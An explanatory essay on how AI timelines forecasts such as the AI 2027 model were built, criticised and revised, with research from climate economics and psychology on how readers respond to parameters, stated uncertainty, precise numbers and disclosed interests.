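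titotal had found the idea of an infinite time horizon absurd, since it seemed to mean completing a task that would take a human forever. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. If the time horizon measures how hard tasks are in themselves, there will always be harder ones and no AI has an infinite horizon. The project uses the time that humans need, and on that definition an AI only has to be able to do everything that humans can do.

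Even if the argument is right, it shows only that growth must speed up eventually, not that it began to do so in 2025 or that α is 10%. On the podcast, the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well with a curve that reaches infinity in 2045 instead of 2027, and be just as justified. Lifland called this "an unavoidable problem currently" and said it would last until forecasters found a trend that more people agreed on how to extend. Outsiders could therefore vary the assumption that contributed most to an early date, but the published model gave them no way to find out who was right.

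### The rebuilt model

The AI Futures Project replaced the entire model in December 2025. With every parameter at its median value, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model's superexponential date and a little over three years later than its exponential date. The project broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Effect on the date |
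|---|---|
| Updated parameters, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year later |
| Less speed-up from AI research before the superhuman coder | 2 years later |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year later |

New data accounted for only 0.6 years of this, because progress in time horizons at 80% success had been slower than the old median parameters predicted. The project said that better modelling had changed its views more than the evidence since April had.

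Part of the two-year item comes from correcting the overlooked assumption that software progress does not get harder as it accumulates. Lifland illustrated the error with an extreme case, an AI that could speed up today's research a million times. If a company already had nearly perfect algorithms, even that AI would make almost no progress, because there would be little left to find. In the new model, each further improvement takes more research effort than the last. The rest of the two years comes from how the old model filled in the speed-up between the present and the superhuman coder. About half of that was due to the bug, and the other half to a choice that now looked too optimistic.

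titotal had objected to the speed-up equation without spotting that it ignored diminishing returns. The critique therefore pointed at the right part of the model and found one of its errors, while the forecasters found the other one later. The rebuild also dealt with the complaint that nobody had tested the old model on the past. The new simulation starts in the 2010s, and its authors use that history to estimate how quickly software improvements get harder to find.

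The new model is more complicated than the old one, and titotal had warned that extra complexity tends to make a model worse when data are sparse. It still relies heavily on superexponential growth, which Lifland gives a 90% chance, though he now draws the reduction per doubling from a wide range. He also set the middle of that range more carefully, by first writing down how hard he thought various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what this implied for the forecast. Kokotajlo reported that switching his own version to a plain exponential moved its date for the automated coder back five years, to 2034. Readers can make the same switch on the website. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues had added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and one on revenue. They thought the shape of the curve mattered much less for the coding measure.

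*The Guardian* reported the later dates under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that this and other articles contained substantial errors. Kokotajlo's median had moved beyond 2027 before *AI 2027* came out, so the model changed more than his beliefs did.

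### Why had reviewers not found this earlier?

Hundreds of people commented on drafts of *AI 2027*, but the forecasters said nobody raised titotal's criticisms before publication. They had sent the timelines write-up to everyone who received the later drafts of the story, but thought almost none of them had looked at it. They estimated that the timelines model had taken about 5% as much effort as the story, which they considered much more valuable. They used the model mainly to check that the story's dates were plausible, which doesn't settle whether they also tuned its numbers to fit those dates.

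A few people reviewed the timelines forecast, most notably the FutureSearch forecasters. But the team mainly wanted them to estimate the parameters and did not ask for comments on the model's structure. Someone asked to supply a doubling time will think hard about doubling times and may never ask what happens after 45 months. These reviewers, who had looked more closely than any other outsiders, then became co-authors.

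The team's presentation of the model probably also hid the problems. Readers of the text learned that each doubling took 10% less time, which sounds modest, but they had to add up the doubling times to see the deadline. Finding the unused RE-Bench calculation required comparing the text with the code. Neither check is difficult, but each takes hours, and reviewers with a long and gripping story to comment on have little reason to spend that time on an appendix. The forecasters could have shown how little the model had been tested, with almost no effort, by listing who had read the code, who had run it and who had only read the story.

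### Making the checking routine

This kind of testing depended on a stranger's spare time and a $500 bounty. In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues proposed that institutions should do it as a matter of course, under the name "adversarial validation". Single teams or individuals usually build the influential models, which Sarma and colleagues think deserve the scrutiny that climate models, intelligence forecasts and economic projections receive. Their plan has four parts:

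- independent teams replicate the leading models, beginning with Cotra's biological anchors, and measure how far each parameter moves the answer;
- other researchers build competing models with different structures, to see whether forecasts agree because they are right or because they share a blind spot;
- "red teams" look for ways in which a forecast could fail, and construct scenarios in which its predictions break down;
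- somebody keeps a public comparison of the assumptions in all the main models.

In the *AI 2027* case, a replication would probably have exposed the interpolation bug and the unused RE-Bench curve, and a test of each parameter would have shown how much depended on α. A red team might well have tried a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The comparison of assumptions could have caught the largest single error, since Davidson's model already allowed for diminishing returns and a table comparing the two models would have had an obvious gap.

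Sarma and colleagues want validators to be independent of the organisations they make forecasts about. They want them spread across universities, charities, governments and international bodies, so that the work does not depend on any one of these. They suggest funding from the US National Science Foundation, the research agencies of the US defence and intelligence services, and private philanthropists. Philanthropists already fund much AI forecasting, so a funder would have to be willing to pay for criticism of work it had also supported. Open Philanthropy did this when it commissioned reviews of its own reports, but those reviewers commented on finished arguments and mostly did not rebuild the models.

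Institutional review would also have left the main dispute open. Validators can show that a forecast depends on α, but they cannot determine its value without better evidence on how time horizons grow. They would have to wait and compare the models with events. Sarma and colleagues also recommend this, but concede that if the shortest forecasts are correct, AI will overtake most of their programme before anyone has built it.

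## Do published parameters make guesses look like measurements?

The *AI 2027* team could correct its coding mistake, but one complaint about models of this kind would apply even to a model without errors. A forecaster has a hunch about when AI will automate coding, turns it into parameters, puts ranges around them, runs a Monte Carlo simulation and publishes a smooth curve with a median. According to the complaint, the curve contains no more knowledge than the hunch, but readers trust it more.

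titotal's critique drew a long discussion on the forum LessWrong. One commenter wrote that if forecasters choose the function, find the result very sensitive to small changes, and pick whatever values feel right, they "might as well draw the graph by hand". The commenter still gave some weight to the intuitions of authors who had predicted AI well before, but thought that an intuition with a matching curve was much weaker evidence than a well-supported trend.

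In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight plotted METR's measurements, drew 50 curves by hand that seemed plausible, and counted how many had reached a given time horizon by each year. The resulting table gives medians of late 2034 for a one-year horizon and late 2037 for a ten-year horizon, but each median includes only the curves that reached that horizon. Only 54% reached ten years by 2050, so a reader can work out from the table that the ten-year median across all 50 curves is 2045 or later.

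According to dynomight, people find mathematical forecasts hard to argue with because the mathematics hides what the made-up numbers mean. Simulation helps when the rules are well understood but their combined effects are too complicated to work out in one's head, as with global temperature. It helps much less with predicting how many countries will have nuclear weapons in 2105. The simpler *AI 2027* method mostly extends one line on a graph, so the mathematics adds little. The equations may even make the forecast look weaker than it is, because a critic can refute them without giving any reason to think AI progress will slow down.

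### A precedent from climate economics

Economists have had the same argument about integrated assessment models, which combine a simplified model of the climate with a model of the economy. The US government used three of them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from one more ton of carbon dioxide. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, began the abstract of his 2013 paper *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* with the answer "Very little." He argued against the models at length in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015).

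His main example is the damage function, which converts warming into lost income. In one leading model, the fraction of GDP that remains after T degrees of warming is

L(T) = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

The modellers choose π₁ and π₂ so that a few degrees of warming costs a few percent of GDP. Pindyck says that no theory or data supports the formula, and that cubing the temperature would be as defensible as squaring it. The choice matters a lot at high temperatures. For a simple comparison, each version can be reduced to its highest power and set to lose 2% of GDP at 3 degrees. At 6 degrees, the squared version then gives a loss of about 7.5% and the cubed version about 14%.

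Pindyck argues that Monte Carlo simulation, which some modellers say takes care of such uncertainty, relies on probability distributions that are also guesses. He compared three plausible distributions for future warming with the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid the warming. A simulation also draws its values within the modeller's chosen equation, so its results don't reflect doubt about the equation itself. The AI Futures Project had a similar problem in 2026, when its August model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that METR's figures implied by November.

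Pindyck also argues that one contested input can outweigh the rest of the model. William Nordhaus estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 a ton, while Nicholas Stern's results implied more than $200, mainly because Nordhaus discounted future damage at a higher rate. Once people agree on the discount rate, Pindyck writes, "the model itself is almost a distraction." The shape of the time-horizon curve has had a similar effect on AI timelines, since Kokotajlo's date moved by five years when he switched to a plain exponential.

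Pindyck traces the problem back to *The Limits to Growth* and similar work in the early 1970s, which predicted that the world would run out of oil, metals and other resources. The argument overlooked that rising prices make people use less and look for substitutes. He thinks people trusted it because the models required a computer to run, although they were little more than a few verbal premises with growth rates attached.

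He still recommends using guesses, by asking experts for the chance of a few bad outcomes and putting the answers into a model that anyone can follow. In his example, the experts see a 20% chance that GDP will be 10% lower in 50 years, a 10% chance that it will be 30% lower, and a 5% chance that it will be 50% lower. The expected loss is 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 7.5% of GDP. Discounted over 50 years, that is worth about 4.6% at a rate of 1% a year and about 0.65% at 5%. The inputs are still opinions, but a reader can see that the discount rate alone changes the answer sevenfold.

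Pindyck's criticism of climate-economy models only partly applies to AI timelines. He complained that the models were large, sometimes poorly documented, and oversold, whereas the AI forecasters published their code and paid people to find mistakes in it. Kokotajlo's calculation from three numbers is close to what Pindyck asks for. Climate-economy models and AI timelines are most alike in the range that matters most, because nobody has data on economies after 5 degrees of warming or on AIs with time horizons of ten years.

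### Probabilities with no method behind them

Some of the numbers in the AI debate have hardly any model behind them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask what readers would do if the two of them predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Readers would ask for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget to do this with AI risk because most probabilities they see come from a grounded method, so any number seems to come from one.

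They see three ways for a forecaster to justify a probability to a sceptic:

- count how often similar events have happened, as car insurers do, although nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened;
- deduce it from a reliable theory, as scientists partly do for asteroid impacts by combining physics with records of smaller impacts;
- appeal to personal judgement, which produces "feelings dressed up as numbers".

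A good forecasting record does little to support the third approach when the event is very unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. If they answer different sets of ordinary questions under a common scoring rule, it takes about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which is better. By similar arithmetic, roughly a thousand questions would be enough if both answered the same ones and all concerned events with a probability below 1%, but nobody has a thousand settled questions that resemble human extinction.

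Narayanan and Kapoor also describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, and policymakers turning those numbers back into vague fears. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

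They object to governments using estimates of extinction risk to justify costly restrictions, because a government owes citizens reasons they could accept. They don't object to publishing forecasts, but they want every forecast to come with an explanation of its process and evidence, and they praise the 2022 persuasion tournament for providing one. They also think forecasters can predict well-defined AI milestones. Their argument is therefore a stronger objection to Carlsmith's 5% estimate than to a forecast of when an automated coder will arrive.

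Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, disagreed about extinction too. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), she argues that probabilities for rare and distant events can be useful to policymakers, partly because they allow forecasters to be held to account. This is a good argument for forecasts whose outcomes can be checked, but a poor one for forecasts of extinction. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the better objection that if the risk is so hard to estimate, they have no basis for their own confident claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

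### Why a clear model may stop people asking questions

Nguyen has written about transparency's effect on audiences as well as on experts. People cannot investigate everything, so they need a signal that they have thought enough. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), Nguyen proposes that the feeling of clarity is one such signal. People keep looking while they are confused and feel they can stop once things seem clear. Anything that produces the feeling of clarity without understanding will therefore end an inquiry too early.

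He thinks numbers are especially good at producing it. They are easy to compare, combine and graph, and someone who can do this feels in command of the subject. At a university where he once worked, departments entered students' test scores into a database that linked each course to official learning outcomes, and those outcomes to the university's "core values". Entering new scores changed the results all the way up the chain. Nguyen could see exactly how his class supported the university's mission, although the scores were weak evidence of whether anyone had received a good education. Being fluent in such a system also makes people look more expert, particularly to outsiders.

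The most popular defence of published models is that readers can change the parameters themselves. Moving a slider and watching the forecast date shift is a good way to learn how the model behaves, but it may also feel like learning about AI. Someone who has tried six doubling times could come away more convinced that doubling times are the right thing to think about.

Nguyen presents his account as a plausible hypothesis that fits findings from several fields, and he accepts that science and administration need numbers. The reception of the *AI 2027* model only partly fits his account. Many people shared the graph without looking further, but titotal could also investigate the published code. Nguyen advises being wary of ideas that are too easy to accept, as people have learned to be with junk food, and looking harder when a system seems to explain everything.

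### What the modellers said about their own numbers

In his reply to the LessWrong commenter, Lifland agreed that the timelines write-up did not prominently say that it relied on "a bunch of non-obvious parameter choices" as well as on trends in data. He had not considered a warning before publication, perhaps because he assumed everyone knew that such forecasts depend on intuitive estimates. He hesitated to add one now because people outside the forum's community might conclude that the forecast was useless, and he thought it was quite informative. He said that this might be motivated reasoning, and that he had been annoyed when earlier forecasts left out the same warning.

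His candour is unusual, but by the standards of reasoning transparency he gave a poor reason for hesitating. Muehlhauser's guidelines are meant to let readers decide how much to update, and a writer who withholds a caveat for fear that readers will update too far makes that decision for them. Lifland made a better point, that the write-up's opening graph showed three sets of estimates side by side, which at least suggested that the numbers depended on who supplied them. The model that replaced it in December 2025 does carry a warning about "intuitive guesses".

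Readers had also misunderstood how the model related to the *AI 2027* scenario. One participant in the discussion reported that most people they had talked to outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the models had not generated the scenario. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the timelines model to a rough estimate that an author makes in the middle of a blog post to check that an idea isn't crazy.

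Kokotajlo thought this undersold the work. He said the team first set the story in 2027 because that was his median for AGI, based on general arguments and a very crude version of the later model. The finished model and some new evidence then moved his median to 2028. The team kept the story in 2027, since changing it would have taken a lot of time and made little difference, and noted the discrepancy in a footnote. Other supplements influenced the story more. The team used the computing forecast directly in the story, and took the fictional AIs' goals from an early version of the supplement on that subject.

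### The case for publishing the guesses

Every forecast of AI contains guesses, and someone who says "probably not for decades" has made as many as someone with a simulation. Publishing the guesses lets readers disagree with a particular one. For example, Lifland told readers who rejected the superexponential curve that the rest of his updated model still gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

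Pindyck considered the defence that experts have implicit models anyway and had better make them explicit. He answered that they can do so without an elaborate model. The best alternative to a simulation with dozens of inputs may be a short list of the opinions that determine the answer. Forecasters can also publish both, as the AI Futures Project did in August 2026 when it explained its three-number calculation before the full model.

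Forecasters can also learn from the equations. People are bad at compounding growth in their heads, and a forecaster may believe three numbers without realising what date they imply. Lifland said that modelling first shortened his timelines and then lengthened them somewhat. Forecasters who change their minds when they see an output were not just illustrating a conclusion. This is moderate evidence, since only the forecasters can report such changes, and Lifland conceded that he had probably tuned the parameters somewhat towards his existing beliefs without meaning to.

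The model could also be a consistency check, as Habryka suggested, which would need less support than a derivation. But a story has to be able to fail the check. Kokotajlo said that the team would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. On the superexponential curve, almost no starting point could have produced a late date, so nearly any story set in the late 2020s would have passed in those runs.

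### Three methods and one forecaster

The August 2026 update raises a subtler question about tuning. The simulation requires a capability level at which an AI counts as an automated coder, and Lifland and colleagues set that level in three ways, by extrapolating METR's time horizons, the speed-up that engineers get from AI, and the revenue of the leading AI company. The three methods gave similar dates, which the team called "a somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness. Kokotajlo was struck that the methods had agreed "independently". He said he had only guessed the parameters, without working out the results in his head, and he became slightly more confident in his forecast.

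The three methods use largely separate data (METR's tests, staff surveys and company accounts) with different flaws, but they share much of the rest. All three use the same simulation of computing power, research staff and AI's contribution to research, so a mistake there would move every date in the same direction. They also share an estimate of how much AI speeds up engineers today. The forecaster sets the finishing line for the time-horizon and revenue methods. In the speed-up method, the model calculates it from today's speed-up and how quickly the gain is doubling, but the forecaster estimates both of those numbers.

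The revenue method shows how much freedom this leaves. The forecasters estimated that the leading company's revenue was growing by a factor of 5 to 7 a year, and guessed what it would be when the automated coder arrived. At a constant growth rate in that range, a guess ten times larger delays the date by 14 to 17 months. Someone who already expects the automated coder in 2028 may find the revenue they imagine for that year a plausible guess.

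By Goldman's ratio, agreement between the methods is strong evidence only if they would probably have disagreed had the forecast been wrong. When one person with a settled view estimates the inputs to all three methods, the dates might well agree even if the forecast is wrong. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in a note that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

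The team found that events were moving at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Stretching the story's schedule to match puts the automated coder in mid-2027, which Kokotajlo saw as a further convergence. The pace comes from comparing the story with events, but the schedule was his own earlier forecast, so the result was always likely to be close to his other estimates.

The forecasters' own estimates differed much more than the methods' results did. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave these all-things-considered dates for the automated coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

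| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters had the same data, equations and choice of methods, but their medians span more than two years and their 90% dates span forty years. Part of the gap arises because Lifland adds time outside the model, while Kokotajlo stays close to its output. Even so, the forecasts are not fully independent, because Kokotajlo had partly deferred to Lifland on how quickly the speed-up from AI was doubling.

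### How to tell estimating from tuning

Forecasters could make it easier to see whether they estimated their parameters or adjusted them until the answer looked right. The simplest precaution is to fix the values before seeing any output. Lifland and colleagues tried to do this in August, but reported that Lifland saw results from the simplified speed-up model before choosing his own values for it. A stronger version would have forecasters send their numbers and reasons to an outsider before running the model, then publish each later change along with its effect on the forecast date. The precaution works least well on simple models, which are the easiest to inspect, because anyone used to doublings can roughly predict what three parameters will give and so tune them without noticing.

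A forecast should also show the dates that its critics' values produce. Kokotajlo's calculation started from a current speed-up of 2 times. With his other numbers unchanged, METR's highest figure of 1.2 gives an automated coder in about May 2029, and the Anthropic staff's average of 4 gives one in about September 2027. A table of such results would be more informative than a single median because readers could assess the source behind each date. It would also reveal parameters that have no range, such as the fixed 10% in the *AI 2027* model.

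The most informative test is to have different people choose parameters for the same model. *AI 2027* did this with the FutureSearch forecasters, whose median date for a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2027 and 2028 from the project's own forecasters. Everyone used the same equations, so the gap of four or five years shows how much the date depended on who chose the parameters. The team deserves credit for reporting this result at the top of its write-up, though the story most people read had only one timeline. Ideally, the outside forecasters would include someone who expects slow progress, and none of them would see the team's values first.

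### Sensitivity auditing

None of these tests changes the equations. People who study models used in government have developed a broader check called sensitivity auditing. Ordinary sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs and measures how much the output changes. Saltelli, in *Five lessons to improve how models serve society*, extends this analysis to the whole process that produced the evidence, including why someone built the model and what they left out.

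*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) builds on work by Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who wanted reviewers from other disciplines and from outside research to help judge science used in policy. The title alludes to Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, in which a priest uses Latin to put off a young man who wants to get married. The paper's seven rules for auditors would raise these questions about an AI timelines model.

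| Rule | Question for an AI forecast |
|---|---|
| Look for rhetorical uses of mathematics | Would three numbers have given the same date as the simulation? |
| Hunt for assumptions | What did the authors assume without writing it down? |
| Detect garbage in, garbage out | Did anyone make an input's range too narrow or too wide to suit a conclusion? |
| Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do | Which choices move the date by years? |
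| Aim for transparency | Can outsiders get the code, the data and the reasons? |
| Do the right sums | Does the model measure what the forecast is about? |
| Analyse uncertainty thoroughly | What happens when several doubtful assumptions change together? |

The AI forecasters do best on transparency, one of the seven rules. They have improved at looking for assumptions and identifying those that most affect their results, though in both cases after critics pushed them.

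Adding detail does not by itself justify more confidence. According to *When All Models Are Wrong* in Issues in Science and Technology, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives wider ranges as climate modellers include more processes and scenarios. The August 2026 forecasters felt somewhat more confident after adding two methods to their model. That may be reasonable if the new methods brought in better evidence, but an auditor would ask them to show that the added confidence did not come only from agreement between the methods.

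Choosing the right calculation may be the hardest rule to satisfy. Habryka pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that METR mostly measures well-specified software tasks, often with tests that check the work, whereas real research involves choosing the project and noticing when it has gone wrong. He expected time horizons based on forecasting, writing or graphic design to follow drastically different curves. Another participant cited preliminary work in which METR's trend was about average across several sets of tasks, but agreed that those tasks were also tidier than real research.

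## How do readers respond to numbers, stated doubt and shown working?

The charge that published parameters give guesses a false authority is partly a claim about readers, and psychologists have run relevant experiments. Most test whether openness makes people trust a number or its author, and fewer test whether it helps them tell a good analysis from a bad one. The second question matters more for reasoning transparency, because a norm that raised trust in sound and unsound forecasts equally would leave readers no better informed.

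### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. To test whether it reduces trust, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the live BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third group saw the figure with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report.

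Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. A further experiment with 2,309 people in the UK used daily deaths, either for the past week or forecast for the next. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each way of expressing doubt changed trust compared with giving the number alone. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

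| Experiments | Trust in the number, with a range | Trust in the number, with a vague statement | Trust in the source, with a range | Trust in the source, with a vague statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four online experiments | −0.15 | −0.55 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| UK, past and forecast deaths | +0.07 | −0.25 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Giving a range did little or no harm to trust. The figures of −0.03, −0.04 and +0.07 are too small to distinguish from zero. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers saw an article reporting 3.9% unemployment. Those who also saw the range of 3.7% to 4.1% thought the figure less certain but trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much. Participants trusted forecasts of deaths about as much as figures for the past week, which is encouraging for forecasters. But Kerr and colleagues never found that stating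 uncertainty raised trust.

These results give another reason to follow Muehlhauser's advice to use numbers for important claims, although the experiments tested only a vague statement that some uncertainty existed, which is less informative than a word such as "likely". Averages can also hide disagreement among readers. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in earlier studies 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

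Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice. Participants preferred confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure". But they did not dislike advisers who gave a range or a probability, and when choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that people disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably".

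Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…*, tested whether adding a range makes people take advice more often. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 people and registered their plans in advance. In most of the studies, sports fans predicted the scores of coming games, saw a statistical model's predictions, and chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's for a cash bonus. They chose the model's prediction about 3 percentage points more often when it came with a range. In the largest study, with 3,842 American football fans, they chose it 33.1% of the time with a range and 30.4% without. The effect went in the same direction in 11 of the 12 studies and was statistically significant in seven.

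Precise numbers can also be persuasive. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, published in 2014. In the first, people judged someone who gave an answer such as "20.85 miles" to be more confident than someone who answered "21 miles". In the second, people guessed the prices of items with help from an audience, and they preferred advice from audience members who had suggested $63 to advice from those who had suggested $60. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that the second experiment had 163 participants.

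Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report from their earlier research that precision stops having this effect once people doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty. An exact date such as November 2027 would therefore impress readers who already respect the forecaster more than it would sceptics. Generalist analysts without credentials may gain less from precision than a professor would among strangers, but more among their own followers.

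### Does openness help readers tell good advice from bad?

One of the 12 studies by Gaertig and Simmons tested whether giving a range helps people tell sound forecasts from random ones. After seeing how the model had done on 15 recent games, 1,205 baseball fans received either sound or random forecasts, with or without a range. They followed the sound forecasts about 8 percentage points more often, so they noticed some of the difference, but the range did not help them notice it. Adding a range raised the share who followed the advice by about 2 points, which could be chance in a study of this size, and the effect was essentially the same for both kinds of forecast.

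In the same study, showing a range raised the share of people who followed the model from 39% to 48% among those whose own guess fell outside the range, and made almost no difference to those whose guess fell inside it. It is useful to learn that one's guess is far from a good model's range. But half the participants saw random forecasts, and a range around a random number can mislead people whose own answer was better.

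Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, but they did not reliably help here either. In three other baseball studies, Gaertig and Simmons varied whether people saw the adviser's past results. In the first, seeing them made people about 4 points less likely to follow an adviser who was guessing at random, which was the right response. In the second, it made people 5 points less likely to follow a sound model, even though the model forecast better than they did. Other researchers have found that people lose faith in a statistical model after watching it make mistakes, even when it makes fewer than they do. In the third, past results made people 9 points more likely to follow a sound model, perhaps because people also learned from them how many hits a game usually has.

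Readers may also miss how much doubt a forecaster is expressing. In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the width of the range around an unemployment figure made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. The participants had nothing to compare the range with. Someone who sees only one AI forecaster's range may likewise notice that the forecaster is unsure, but not whether the range is unusually wide.

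Irrelevant mathematics can make research look better. In *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees rated the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson chose one abstract at random and added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense in either abstract, but people rated the abstract containing it 4.7 points higher on average.

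| Field of degree | People | Advantage of the abstract with the meaningless equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

Only the last two groups showed a statistically significant advantage. Experience reading research did not weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson warns that the groups may differ in something besides mathematical training, and the experiment was small and does not seem to have been directly replicated. But a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues similarly found that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

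Eriksson's result suggests that people who cannot follow an equation may count it in an author's favour, and most readers of a forecast cannot check whether its equations deserve that credit. The result doesn't show that readers overrate the equations in an AI timelines model, because those equations are relevant to the model's subject.

### When advisers disclose their interests

Muehlhauser's guidelines ask authors to disclose conflicts of interest so that readers can allow for them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can backfire. In the version of their experiment in Cain's dissertation, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students played either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Advisers, who had examined the jar closely, suggested a value. Some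 advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimator guessed high.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of six jars of money with help from advisers. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers with an interest in accuracy suggested an average of $16.48. Those with an interest in high guesses suggested $20.16 if the estimators did not know about it, and $24.16 if they did. Estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them with less money and the advisers with more. A later experiment with house prices in Pittsburgh had a similar result.

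Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the audience to discount what they say, and because they may feel less guilty about bias once they have warned people. If the second reason applies to forecasts, writers who have labelled a number as a guess may feel freer to publish a bold one, though these experiments did not test that.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure people to follow advice. In another experiment, advisers stood to gain if people chose the worse of two prize draws. Of the people advised to choose it, 52% did so when the adviser's interest was secret and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. People who knew of the interest trusted the advice less, but felt that refusing it would amount to calling the adviser corrupt. The effect weakened when people could decide in private or had time to think, so it probably matters little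 to someone reading a forecast alone.

Researchers disagree about how general these results are. In some experiments, disclosure reduced bias because advisers had reputations to protect or audiences could punish them. Cain and Banker (2020) object in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these advisers knew roughly what the true value was, so anyone who exaggerated was plainly lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars to study advisers who cared about their reputations, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

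AI forecasters are closer to the situation that worries Cain and Banker. Nobody knows the true date, any bias is probably unintentional, and feedback on long-range forecasts takes years. But the forecasters' pay does not depend directly on persuading readers of an early date, whereas the advisers' pay depended on high guesses.

A different experiment in Cain's dissertation is more relevant to labelled guesses. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, which was then 281 million. They first gave each student a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. They told some students that the figure came from someone trying to make them guess high, others that it came from someone trying to make them guess low, and others that it was random. The students' answers moved strongly towards the figure, an effect psychologists call anchoring, and the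 warnings made no significant difference.

According to Loewenstein and colleagues, people took a single piece of advice from someone with a conflict of interest almost at face value, but gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. On closer analysis, this worked only if the conflicted advice was clearly biased, people knew which adviser had the conflict, and they received both pieces of advice at the same time. This gives some support for publishing several forecasters' numbers side by side, although readers of AI forecasts rarely have a source that they know to be unbiased.

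### What newspapers did with a labelled default

In January 2026, a clear label also failed to prevent confusion outside the laboratory. The website for the AI Futures Project's new model opened with Lifland's median values, labelled as his at the top left. According to the AI Futures Project, *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* all implied that the dates shown were Kokotajlo's.

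The four newspapers also compared the year the *AI 2027* team had considered most likely with the date the new model gave when every parameter was set to its median. These are different kinds of date, and because the median is usually later, the comparison can show a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. Three articles, including one in the business magazine *Inc*, implied that the team had been confident about 2027.

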